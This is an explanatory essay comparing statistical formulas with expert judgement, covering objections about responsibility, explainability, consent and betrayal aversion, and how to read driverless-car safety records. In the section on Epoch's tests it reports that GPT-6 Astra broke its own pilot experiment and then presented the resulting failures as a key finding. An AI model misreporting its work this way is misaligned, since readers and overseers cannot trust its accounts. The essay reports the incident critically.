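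The psychologist Robert Holt objected in 1958 that many of these contests handicapped the clinicians, who had to predict outcomes they knew little about from information they would not have chosen. His complaint was reasonable for some of the early studies, but it does not explain the whole pattern. Grove and colleagues found that formulas kept their advantage whether or not the judges were experienced, and that clinicians did relatively worse when the data included interviews, which many of them would have asked for. Holt's criticism is stronger as a limit on where the results apply. A formula needs a stock of past cases with known outcomes, and nobody has one for many decisions, such as whether to merge two particular companies.

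### Why a formula can beat the expert behind it

Robyn Dawes's 1979 paper "The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making" largely explains why a few sums can outperform a trained person who sees the same facts. A linear model multiplies each fact by a weight and adds up the results. Dawes called a model improper if its weights were not the statistically best ones.

In one of the data sets Dawes used, graduate students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' grades from ten facts about each student, such as test scores and ratings by classmates. Dawes compared their forecasts with those of several formulas that used the same ten facts.

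| How the forecast was made | Correlation with actual grades |
|---|---|
| Human judges, on average | 0.33 |
| Formulas that copied each judge, on average | 0.50 |
| Weights chosen at random, but with the right sign | 0.51 |
| Weights fitted to some students and tested on others | 0.57 |
| Equal weights | 0.60 |

The second row is the strangest. To copy a judge, a researcher looks only at that judge's forecasts and finds the weights that best reproduce them, without using the actual grades. The copy knows nothing the judge doesn't, yet it predicts better because it is consistent. A person may rate the same application differently on a tired afternoon or after reading a brilliant one. If those variations have nothing to do with the outcome, then:

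judge's correlation with the outcome = copy's correlation with the outcome × judge's correlation with the copy

If a formula that copies a judge correlates 0.50 with grades, and the judge's forecasts correlate 0.66 with the formula's, then the judge's forecasts will correlate only 0.33 with grades (0.50 × 0.66 = 0.33). Some of a judge's departures from the formula may reflect real insight. But the formulas predicted better than the judges, so losing any such insight reduced accuracy less than removing the inconsistency improved it.

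*Data integration in legal evaluations* (Faust, 1989) cites research suggesting that experts mostly just add up the evidence, though many believe they do something more sophisticated. Simple linear models can usually reproduce the judgements of clinicians who say they are reading complex patterns. People often struggle to work out how even two or three variables interact, and more data does not necessarily make them more accurate.

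Equal weights do well when the facts all point towards the same outcome and tend to go together, as good test scores and good previous grades do, because changing the weights then hardly changes who ranks highest. Fitted weights also reflect some chance patterns in the sample, and with a small sample this can reduce accuracy more than fitting improves it.

Experts still have to decide which facts matter and often have to observe them. Dawes described research by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The doctors rated several features of each sample and then gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the doctors' ratings of the separate features did, because the doctors had observed the relevant features but combined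 them poorly.

### The broken leg

Meehl thought that people should sometimes overrule a formula. In his best-known example, a sociologist's equation gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then the sociologist learns that the professor has just broken a leg. It would be silly to stick with the equation, which has no term for broken legs because they are too rare to have appeared in the data.

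The example is persuasive because a broken leg is easy to verify and almost guarantees that the person will stay home that night. A parole officer's impression that a prisoner has changed may feel just as decisive, but it is neither easy to verify nor a near guarantee of how the prisoner will behave. People who may overrule a formula whenever they spot something special therefore have to be good at telling which exceptions are real.

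How good can be worked out for a yes-or-no decision. Each override turns a wrong answer into a right one or a right answer into a wrong one, so:

accuracy after overrides = formula's accuracy + share of cases overridden × (2 × share of overrides that are right − 1)

Suppose a formula is right 83% of the time and a person overrules it in one case in ten. If six in ten of those overrides are right, accuracy rises to 85%. If only three in ten are right, it falls to 79%. When both kinds of error are equally harmful, overriding helps only if more than half of the overrides are right. This is hard to achieve because the person has to find cases where a generally accurate formula is wrong more than half the time.

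In much of the evidence, people do worse than a rule even when they can see its answer and override it. The 1989 review by Dawes, Faust and Meehl includes an experiment by Leli and Filskov on recognising progressive brain damage from test results. The rule was right 83% of the time. Experienced clinicians were right 58% of the time on their own and 75% when they also saw the rule's answer, so their bad overrides outnumbered their good ones by eight for every 100 patients. Less experienced clinicians improved from 63% to 68% when they saw the answer.

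Hoffman, Kahn and Li found something similar outside the clinic in a 2018 study of 15 companies that had introduced a job test for service workers. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendation ended up with workers who left sooner. Managers care about more than how long a worker stays, so some of those exceptions may have been worthwhile for other reasons.

People also sometimes catch real errors. A technical fault caused a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to display wrong risk scores for some calls. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. These workers could hear what the caller said and look up records. Extra information also seems to explain many of the experts' wins in the 136 studies. In seven of the eight studies that clearly favoured the experts,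 they had more information than the formula.

Knowing something that the formula doesn't is a much better reason to override it than weighing the same facts differently. An organisation can check which kind of override it is getting by asking for the reason before the outcome is known and later counting how many overrides were right.

### What a comparison can leave out

A comparison can mislead even when it covers the same cases. Carroll and colleagues could follow only the prisoners whom the Pennsylvania board had released. If the interviewers were good at spotting the most dangerous people, those people stayed in prison, where they had no chance to reoffend, and the data omit the interviewers' best predictions. The correlation of 0.06 may therefore understate their skill.

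The same gap appears wherever a decision determines whose outcomes are observed. Suppose a formula rates 100 loan applicants as bad risks, and a bank officer lends to ten of them after meeting them all. Nine repay. The formula may be too harsh, and about 90 of the 100 would have repaid. Or the officer may be good at spotting reliable borrowers and have picked out the ten best. The repayments can't show which explanation is right, because the other 90 applicants never received loans.

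Kleinberg and colleagues found a partial way round this in a 2018 study of bail decisions in New York City. Some judges release more defendants than others, although they see similar cases. The researchers took the people whom lenient judges had released, whose later behaviour was on record, and had an algorithm choose which of them to detain until the detention rate matched a stricter judge's. They estimated that the algorithm could reduce failures, mostly missed court dates, by up to about 25% without detaining more people. The method can test a machine that is stricter than the lenient judges, but not one that would release people whom every judge detained.

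Comparing a machine with people who perform poorly can also make it look good. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) compared AI models with 12 junior accountants for Mercor, a company that sells AI evaluations and expert data. The accountants scored about 37% on average, and Claude Opus 5 beat even the best of them. On four of the tasks, the model succeeded in all 20 attempts and took less than ten minutes each time, while most of the accountants' attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours.

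Barton acknowledges that the accountants were junior, worked without AI, and did simplified versions of a harder set of tasks. The result is strong evidence for a firm that would otherwise give short, well-defined jobs to a junior working alone. But in most firms a senior colleague checks a junior's work, and many juniors now use AI, so the relevant alternative is a reviewed or assisted junior, whom Barton did not test.

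A machine can also do much worse for one group than it does on average. In 2018, Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. IBM's program was wrong for 12% of faces overall, for 0.3% of lighter-skinned men and for 34.7% of darker-skinned women. The claim that the machine could not judge darker-skinned women was close to the truth, whatever its overall error rate. A buyer should therefore ask for error rates for each group the system will serve, based on enough cases in each group to make those rates meaningful.

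### Language models and real work

Developers usually measure language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with answers that are easy to grade. A benchmark tests every model on the same cases, but those cases may not resemble the work the model will do. The benchmark may also be faulty. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed several benchmarks in October 2026. It verified one, judged three to be flawed and lacked the information to assess four others (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

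Epoch's staff ran a more direct test by giving six models 11 tasks from their daily work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and grading the results as they would a colleague's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over.

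A model that meets 65% of the criteria may have done less than 65% of the job, because the criteria it misses may be the important ones. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Someone who read only the write-up would have learned something false. Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or sent back every one of these tasks if a person had submitted it.

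A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models. Again, none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. A model can therefore lead such an index and still be unable to take over the work.

The test covers a handful of tasks at one small employer, whose staff presumably also fall short of their own standard sometimes. The results can also become outdated quickly. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 now usually gets it right the first time, and Epoch has partly automated that step. The claim "AI cannot do this job" is best split into separate claims about tasks, each with a date.

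Accuracy scores also tend not to show how often a model guesses wrongly instead of declining to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with factual questions on many topics. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model fails to answer correctly, including those it declines to answer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort setting. Yet Astra ranked second among all models in the firm's overall index, and second in factual accuracy.

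These results are compatible, because a model can answer many questions correctly and still often give wrong answers to the rest instead of declining to answer. Suppose a model with a 59% rate answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. It will answer about 24 wrongly and decline to answer 16. A hypothetical second model that answers only 50 correctly but has a 10% rate will answer 5 wrongly and decline to answer 45. The first model is more accurate, but the second is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about one and a half times as much harm as no answer, as it surely does for a lawyer looking up a precedent.

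An overall ranking has to weigh different kinds of error the same way for everybody. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a version of its index in October that bases 10% of a model's score on factual accuracy and 5% on avoiding wrong guesses. Those weights may suit some users, but the separate score for avoiding wrong guesses is more useful to someone who needs a model that admits when it doesn't know.

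### A fair test of AI in breast screening

The MASAI trial in Sweden avoids most of these problems. Kristina Lång of Lund University and colleagues tested whether AI could take over part of the work of reading mammograms, the X-rays used in breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to either this standard procedure or one supported by AI. In the AI group, a program scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms with lower scores, and two read those with the highest.

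Random assignment meant the groups differed only by chance. The human alternative was the normal practice of working radiologists. The test was done during actual work, with real patients whose treatment depended on the result.

Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure. They had 44% fewer readings to do, and the false alarm rate was similar, at 1.5% with AI and 1.4% without. Detecting more cancers is not automatically a benefit, because some tumours grow too slowly to ever cause harm. The researchers therefore chose interval cancers, which are discovered between screenings, as their main outcome. Many of these are cancers that the screening missed, so counting them also provides outcomes for women whom the radiologists had cleared.

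*The Lancet* published the results for interval cancers in 2026. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, a ratio of 0.88. Allowing for chance, the true ratio could plausibly be between 0.65 and 1.18, so the trial does not prove that AI reduces interval cancers. The researchers had set out to show that AI was no more than 20% worse. The results met that standard, and AI reduced the number of readings by nearly half.

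The MASAI trial only partly addresses a patient's objection that a machine can't judge an individual mammogram as well as a doctor. It compared one or two radiologists using AI with two radiologists working without it, and a radiologist looked at every image. A hospital that wanted to let the program clear low-risk mammograms by itself would need another trial, since MASAI did not test that. The hospital would also need to check that its X-ray machines, patients and radiologists were similar enough to those in Sweden for the results to apply.

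## Objections that accuracy figures cannot settle

Suppose a hospital repeats the Swedish mammography trial with its own patients and gets equally good results. A patient might still object that nobody would be held responsible for a cancer the program missed, or that nobody asked her before changing the procedure. Some of these objections are good reasons to limit what a machine decides, even if it decides better than people do.

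### Who answers for a failure

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that a machine that learns can do harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed, and called this a responsibility gap. The programmers didn't choose the rule the machine learned from its data, and neither they nor the operator could have predicted it. Punishing the machine would be pointless. Even if such machines harm fewer people than surgeons do, their victims can't hold someone to account, as a drunk surgeon's patient could.

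Lawmakers can respond by assigning responsibility in advance. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat will be immune from prosecution for how an authorised car drives itself, and a named company will be responsible for its driving. Similarly, in aviation, once a crew departs from its clearance to follow a resolution advisory from TCAS, a collision-avoidance system, the controller is no longer responsible for separating that aircraft from others affected by the manoeuvre. New EU liability rules, which cover products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product, so victims of a defect can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless.

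A bereaved family may want someone to blame as well as compensation. But human error often leaves nobody to blame either. A careful radiologist who misses a faint tumour has done nothing wrong. And most machine failures involve people who chose to install the system, set its threshold or ignored early complaints, and they can answer for those choices.

This reply works only if the law puts responsibility on someone who had real control. A company could instead pay a person to watch a nearly perfect machine for hours and blame that person for the one failure they miss. The public might accept this, since people blame the machine less for a crash in a car with shared control if the human also made a mistake.

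### The demand for an explanation

A doctor who consults a specialist expects to be able to ask why the specialist recommends a treatment. In 1983 the computer scientist William Swartout argued that a medical program should meet the same standard. Many of today's most accurate programs, which critics call black boxes, can't meet it. Their predictions come from a great many numerical weights, set automatically from data, that no person can read as reasons.

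Alex London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, replied in 2019 that medicine often fails this standard. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies mood. They rely on evidence that these drugs work. Explanations, however, have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes far more tissue than the tumour, because they believed taking more would stop the cancer returning. Clinical trials eventually showed this was false.

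London concludes that where knowledge of causes is incomplete, proof that something works matters more than an explanation of how it works. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is evidence that it brings patients offsetting benefits. He would allow a program to do only the tasks for which it has been validated, and he would require trials against standard care first and repeated checks as medical practice changes.

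One of London's examples also helps his critics. A program that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated people with asthma as less likely to die. This matched the data, because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where more of them survived. But a hospital that used the ratings to decide whom to send home would have endangered those patients. Rich Caruana and colleagues therefore preferred a less accurate model whose workings they could see and correct. London answers that the program correctly predicted who would die under current care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different question. That is true, but someone has to notice the difference, and a test on more records from the same hospitals would not have revealed it. The demand for an explanation is therefore partly a demand for accuracy, since inspecting a program can expose errors that its tests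 miss.

*The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) argues that preferring an accurate black box to a program doctors understand could itself be a "lethal prejudice", London's phrase for the opposite preference, because a program benefits patients only if doctors use it and interpret its output correctly. Researchers can check the argument by measuring how well doctors do with each kind of program.

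### Whether reliability is enough

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek offer one account of when a person may believe a machine that nobody can explain. *Grounds for trust* (2019) deals with computer simulations, which may take more steps than anyone could follow. Their account, computational reliabilism, draws on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For example, people are justified in believing what they see even if they know nothing about how eyes work. The grounds for thinking a simulation reliable include tests of the software, checks that small changes don't upset the results, its history of success and failure, and the knowledge of the experts who built it.

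In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning and argues that high accuracy is not enough. In 2016, the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang used about 1,850 identity photographs to train a program to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. Given one photograph from each group, the program would rank them correctly about 95% of the time. To check that it wasn't memorising the photographs, Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%, about what guessing would achieve.

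Durán argues that seeing which facial features the program used would not help, because the curve of a mouth does not justify believing that someone is a criminal. In Durán's view, the program cannot justify such a belief because it lacks the scientific backing that a reliable method needs. A defender of measured performance could reach the same conclusion more simply. The program had been tested on only one set of photographs, in which "criminal" meant someone wanted or convicted, and nobody had shown that it could pick out offenders in a crowd.

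Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, argue that a doctor who relies on an opaque but reliable program may still not know that its diagnosis is right. They assume that knowledge has to be safe, meaning that the belief could not easily have been false. If a program is wrong for two patients in a hundred, the doctor can't tell whether her patient is one of them. But doctors are often in the same position with ordinary blood tests, and they act on the results anyway. Lack of knowledge is a reason to order a second test when one is cheap, but it is less clearly a reason to prefer a method that is wrong more often.

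*Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt 2026) objects that a program produces beliefs only through a person who reads its output, so an assessment of reliability has to include that person and the ethical stakes. The person also needs grounds she can see for thinking the process reliable, and an institution usually has to supply them because she can't run the tests herself. This seems right, and computational reliabilism can accept it. A patient could fairly ask her doctor who tested the program and on whom, even if neither of them could follow its calculations.

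Software can also generate an explanation after the fact. Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and colleagues argue, according to the trade publication HealthExec, that such explanations come from a second, simpler model that imitates the black box, which still makes the decision. The second model may therefore give a reason that played no part in the decision. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, published in the *Hastings Center Report*, replies that even an approximation can help doctors understand a program and make doctor and program more accurate together. That is a sound case for using these explanations to spot errors, but it does little for a patient who wants to know the real reason for a decision. A review of the debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on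 their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

### The right to contest a decision

London's argument concerns treatments, which a patient can usually refuse. People can't refuse a court's sentence or an employer's rating in the same way, and they may need reasons to fight it. Houston's school district used secret software to score teachers by their pupils' test results, and could dismiss those with low scores. The district said it could not correct one teacher's data without rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which would cost money and might change everyone else's scores. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores.

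A low error rate would not have resolved the Houston teachers' objection. Even if only one score in a thousand had been wrong, the teacher who received it would still have needed a way to find the mistake and get it corrected. But contesting a decision doesn't always require an explanation of the algorithm. A teacher who can see her data can notice that it includes a pupil she never taught, and an appeal panel can reassess her work without examining the software.

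European law gives people some protection from automated decisions, however accurate the system is. Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human review, give their point of view and contest the decision.

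Because of the word "solely", a company could avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the machine recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023 by ruling that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. In 2025 it ruled that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles a company actually applied to their data. Giving them a complicated formula is not enough, but telling them how different data would have changed the result may be.

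The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring and lending. Article 14 requires providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, reject or reverse its output, and stop it. The article also requires them to stay aware of automation bias. Article 86 lets people who suffer a significant adverse decision ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

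These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The digital omnibus, an amendment the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones the oversight duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. It does not postpone Article 86, but that article covers only high-risk systems, and the omnibus delays the rules that define them. Someone refused a loan in the meantime may do better to rely on the GDPR.

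### Consent, and who bears the harm

A passenger who books a driverless taxi accepts its risks, but nearby cyclists are exposed to them without having agreed. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The company stood to profit from the test, and she had no say in it. Doctors can't enrol patients in a trial without asking them, even if the new treatment will probably help.

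Nobody asks cyclists to consent to human drivers either. If every road user had to agree before a safer kind of car could use the roads, any one of them could keep everyone exposed to the older, larger risk. An elected authority can decide for the public, provided it publishes the safety record and can withdraw permission. This is a good reply to the objection about consent once the evidence shows that the risk has fallen, but a weaker one during early testing, when nobody knows whether it has.

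The reply also assumes that the risk falls for the people who didn't choose it. Suppose a new driving system cuts a city's road deaths from 100 a year to 70, but deaths among cyclists rise from 10 to 15. Published figures for each group would show this trade-off, but not whether it is fair. Someone who considers only total deaths would accept the system, while someone else might object that cyclists should not die to make drivers safer. But if the city rejected the system, 30 more people would die each year.

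Even when a machine prevents more deaths than it causes, it may be possible to make it safer. US regulators counted more than 290 people killed by airbags in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008, many of them children, although airbags saved far more lives. Carmakers responded by making airbags inflate less forcefully, and safety campaigners urged parents to put children in the back seat. The number of lives saved would have been a poor defense of the original design, because the design could be improved.

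Sometimes no redesign can make a system treat two groups equally in every respect. Imagine that a program screens 1,000 people in each of two groups and flags those likely to commit another crime.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Will reoffend** | 500 | 200 |
| **Reoffenders flagged** | 350 (70%) | 140 (70%) |
| **Others wrongly flagged** | 150 of 500 (30%) | 60 of 800 (7.5%) |
| **Share of flags that are correct** | 70% | 70% |

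A program that flags likely reoffenders can be right equally often when it flags people in groups A and B, and can catch the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet people in group A who would not reoffend can be four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017 that if groups reoffend at different rates and flags are equally reliable in both, an imperfect program can't also have equal rates of misses and false alarms in both. Someone therefore has to make a moral choice about which kind of equality matters most.

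### The airbag experiments

People can also object to the way a machine causes harm. *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task* (Aimone, Ball and King-Casas, 2015) describes a 2003 study in which Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff asked people to choose between two cars that differed only in their airbags. With the first airbag, a driver in a serious crash had a 2% chance of dying. With the second, the chance was 1%, plus a 0.01% chance that the airbag itself would kill someone who would otherwise have survived.

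Koehler and Gershoff asked people to choose between two cars with different airbags. In 10,000 serious crashes, 200 drivers would die in the first car and 101 in the second, including one killed by the airbag itself. More than two-thirds chose the first car, accepting 99 more deaths to avoid the one caused by the airbag. They hadn't misread the numbers. When Koehler and Gershoff offered the same risks, 2% and 1.01%, without mentioning that an airbag could kill anyone, people chose the lower one. Experiments with vaccines and smoke alarms gave similar results. Koehler and Gershoff call this betrayal aversion, a special dislike of harm from something meant to protect. It bears directly on collision avoidance in aircraft, because the warning system TCAS itself causes a few near collisions.

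The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that it is a mistake to choose a less safe airbag because the safer one carries a small risk of killing the occupant itself. Punishing betrayal makes sense with a babysitter or a guard, who might otherwise betray someone again, but an airbag cannot be loyal or disloyal. Koehler and Gershoff answer that when an airbag kills someone, the harm goes beyond the death, because people lose trust in carmakers and regulators and feel less safe everywhere. Sunstein replies that this is circular, since those further harms occur only because people are already averse to betrayal.

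Sunstein's reply is too quick, because fear is unpleasant even when it is unreasonable, and someone may prefer to avoid it. Still, peace of mind hardly seems worth doubling one's chance of dying in a crash, and later experiments suggest that many people would agree on reflection. In *Safety First?*, Koehler and Gershoff found that betrayal aversion weakened when people saw the risks as pictures or chose for someone else. People who would pick the safer airbag for a friend but not for themselves have some reason to doubt their own choice.

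An adult who has seen the figures and still wants the first airbag should probably be free to buy it, since she bears most of the risk. A regulator who banned the second airbag would impose that preference on everyone else, and 99 more people would die in every 10,000 serious crashes. Not everyone shares the preference. When Aimone and colleagues tested 56 students in trust games played for money, 45% wanted better odds when a person might betray them than when chance decided the outcome, while for 32% the reverse was true.

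Similar preferences could affect the regulation of cars. *Death by automation* (Huang, Van Cranenburgh and Chorus, 2020) describes a 2017 study by Overakker in which people gave a death caused by an automated car's software bug about four times the weight of a death caused by a conventional car. A government that adopted this weighting would reject automated cars until their death rate was about a quarter of that of conventional cars. Until then, it would allow preventable deaths in conventional cars.

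### Skills that fade

Even a machine that outperforms people today may leave them unable to cope without it. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopy. When the doctors worked without AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so differences between patients may explain part of the fall.

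One reply is to include doctors' loss of skill in the calculation. Suppose a program misses 2% of tumours and an unaided doctor misses 5%. If the program is out of service for one case in 50, and doctors who have lost practice miss 10% of tumours in those cases, the overall miss rate is 0.98 × 2% + 0.02 × 10%, or about 2.2%, still less than half the original 5%.

That calculation holds only if breakdowns happen at random, but a machine often hands control back to people when the task is hardest. In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew lost control of an aircraft they could have flown safely, and all 228 people on board died. Airlines can respond by making pilots practise flying by hand, and hospitals can schedule some examinations without AI, though accuracy will be somewhat lower on those days.

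Practice can keep people skilled enough to serve as a backup, but skilled people can also check whether the machine still works well. If every radiologist learned to read scans from the program's markings, a hospital would struggle to notice that the program had got worse. Some people also value being good at their work, and a calculation of missed tumours does not measure that.

### Separating mistakes from values

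*An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) lists a dozen causes of people's reluctance to use algorithms and groups them by whether they concern the person's sense of self, technology in general or the particular task. Sorting the causes by what could answer them is more useful for deciding how much weight to give an objection.

| Why someone refuses the algorithm | Mistake or value? | What could answer it |
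|---|---|---|
| They don't know how well it performs | Often a mistake | Its results beside a person's on the same cases |
| They forgive a doctor's error but not a program's | Usually a mistake | One standard for both |
| They think it ignores something important | Depends on the facts | A check of whether the missing factor changes outcomes |
| It serves someone else's goal | Conflict of interest | A different goal, or a share of the gains |
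| They want to make the choice themselves | Value | Only the price of choosing can be shown |
| They think a person should decide who goes to jail | Value | A moral argument |

One study in the survey shows how easily these causes are confused. Ride-hailing drivers often ignored an algorithm that told them where to wait for passengers, especially when its advice went against their experience. The algorithm was designed to make the best use of the drivers as a group, and some of them may have earned more by ignoring it. Sunstein and Gaffe acknowledge that this weakens the case for calling the drivers' behaviour algorithm aversion.

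Sunstein and Gaffe suggest that good performance data might reduce even moral objections. They point out that a moral objection may be an unexamined rule of thumb, or may rest on a belief that the algorithm overlooks something. If a person drops an objection to automated bail decisions after learning that an algorithm would jail fewer people without increasing crime, the objection was at least partly about results. Someone who still objects isn't necessarily irrational. Sunstein and Gaffe accept that people may choose their own holidays and investments, even if they end up somewhat worse off, because they "prefer to be subjects rather than objects". That argument is much weaker for a judge, whose choice determines someone else's freedom.

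### If the machine never erred

Asking people whether they would still object if the machine never made a mistake helps to separate the two kinds of objection. If the machine were only better than people, they could still worry about who would pay for a failure or take over after one.

A cyclist who fears driverless cars because nobody asked her to accept the danger would probably drop her objection if the cars were perfectly safe. Her objection depends on the size of the risk, and she and the regulator can argue about how small it must be. A pilot who opposes automation because crews forget how to fly might also drop his objection if the automation never failed. If he would still object, he values flying for its own sake, and better safety figures won't change his mind.

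A defendant might well object to being sentenced by a program even if it always predicted correctly who would commit another crime. She could insist that a court should punish her for what she has done, tell her why, and listen to her reply. Many people seem to share some of this objection. In experiments, people disliked having machines make moral decisions even when the decisions turned out well.

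People who object to an automated system can be asked whether they would still object if it made no mistakes, but they first need to agree on what counts as a mistake. For example, perfect cost predictions would not have fixed the American program that used them to choose patients for extra care. Some decisions, such as what to name a child, may have no correct answer. Anyone who would still object should say what people would lose, such as a hearing or a choice, and whether a human review or a right to opt out would restore it.

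## Reading a safety record: the case of driverless cars

Crash records can show whether driverless cars hurt too many people, but only in comparison with the right figures for human drivers. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has the longest public record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five US metropolitan areas with nobody at the wheel. Waymo reports that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

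To check that figure, a reader has to define the event, count the exposure (here, miles driven), choose a human baseline for the same roads and period, and correct for unreported crashes. The reader can then compute the rate and its margin of error, and should also ask who collected the data.

### What counts as a crash

Police records, the main source on human crashes, leave out most minor ones because drivers rarely call the police over a scratched bumper. Robotaxi companies have to report much smaller incidents to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. In 41% of the crashes Waymo reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Dividing all these reports by miles driven and comparing the result with police figures would make robotaxis look far worse than they are.

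NHTSA changed its crash reporting rules in June 2025, creating a new mismatch between robotaxi and human crash data. Companies must now report any crash that does more than $1,000 of damage. They must report a less damaging crash without injuries only if it involved a single vehicle or the robotaxi was the striking vehicle. No human crash data follow that rule, so Waymo (2025) stopped comparing its minor crashes with those of human drivers. Someone who looks only at the number of reports might mistake the effect of the new rule for an improvement in the cars.

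Waymo now concentrates on crashes that hurt someone or set off an airbag, which both kinds of record capture fairly well. It puts a crash in its most severe category only if the police reported that it killed or incapacitated someone. It counts the crash no matter who caused it or whether the injured person was inside the car. If Waymo can't get the police report in time, it marks the case "unknown" and presumably leaves it out of the count.

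Readers can also easily compare the wrong units. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 3.2 trillion miles of driving, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so the fair comparison is with 3.3. If its rate were compared with 1.9 instead, a fleet as safe as human drivers would look more than 70% worse.

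### Counting the miles

A growing fleet can have more crashes every year while each car gets safer. Waymo's cars drove about 51 million miles between April and June 2026, roughly as many as they drove without a human driver from 2021 to 2024.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US car insurers, could calculate a crash rate for Waymo but not for its rivals. Companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. For Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, IIHS researchers identified 41 driverless crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. Without the mileage, nobody outside the company can tell whether 41 is high for the distance driven. A company with a bad record also has less reason to publish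 its mileage, so Waymo's results are a poor guide to its competitors' safety.

Crashes per vehicle mile isn't the right measure for every purpose, because robotaxis drive empty between passengers. Suppose half of a robotaxi's miles are empty, and it has 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Per mile of passenger travel, it would have 64% fewer than people driving themselves. But ordinary taxis also drive without passengers, so someone choosing between a robotaxi and a taxi might reasonably use the 82% figure.

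### Choosing the human baseline

Waymo estimates that human drivers have 0.39 serious-injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix, so a single national average would be a poor baseline for at least one of those cities.

Streets within a city differ too, and robotaxis don't spread their driving across a city as private cars do. Waymo adjusts for this by dividing each city into small areas and weighting the human crash rate in each by how much its own cars drive there:

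baseline = sum over all areas of (share of robotaxi miles in the area × human crash rate in the area)

Suppose human drivers crash 6 times per million miles downtown and twice per million in the suburbs. If they do a quarter of their driving downtown, their citywide rate is 3. If robotaxis do three-quarters of their driving downtown, human drivers with the same mix of miles would have a rate of 5. A robotaxi fleet with 4 crashes per million miles would be safer than human drivers on the same streets, although its rate is higher than the citywide human rate.

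Waymo excludes freeways from the comparison because it has driven few miles on them. It also excludes them from the human baseline, which keeps the comparison fair because human drivers generally crash less often per mile on freeways. The 95% figure therefore doesn't measure how safely the cars drive on freeways.

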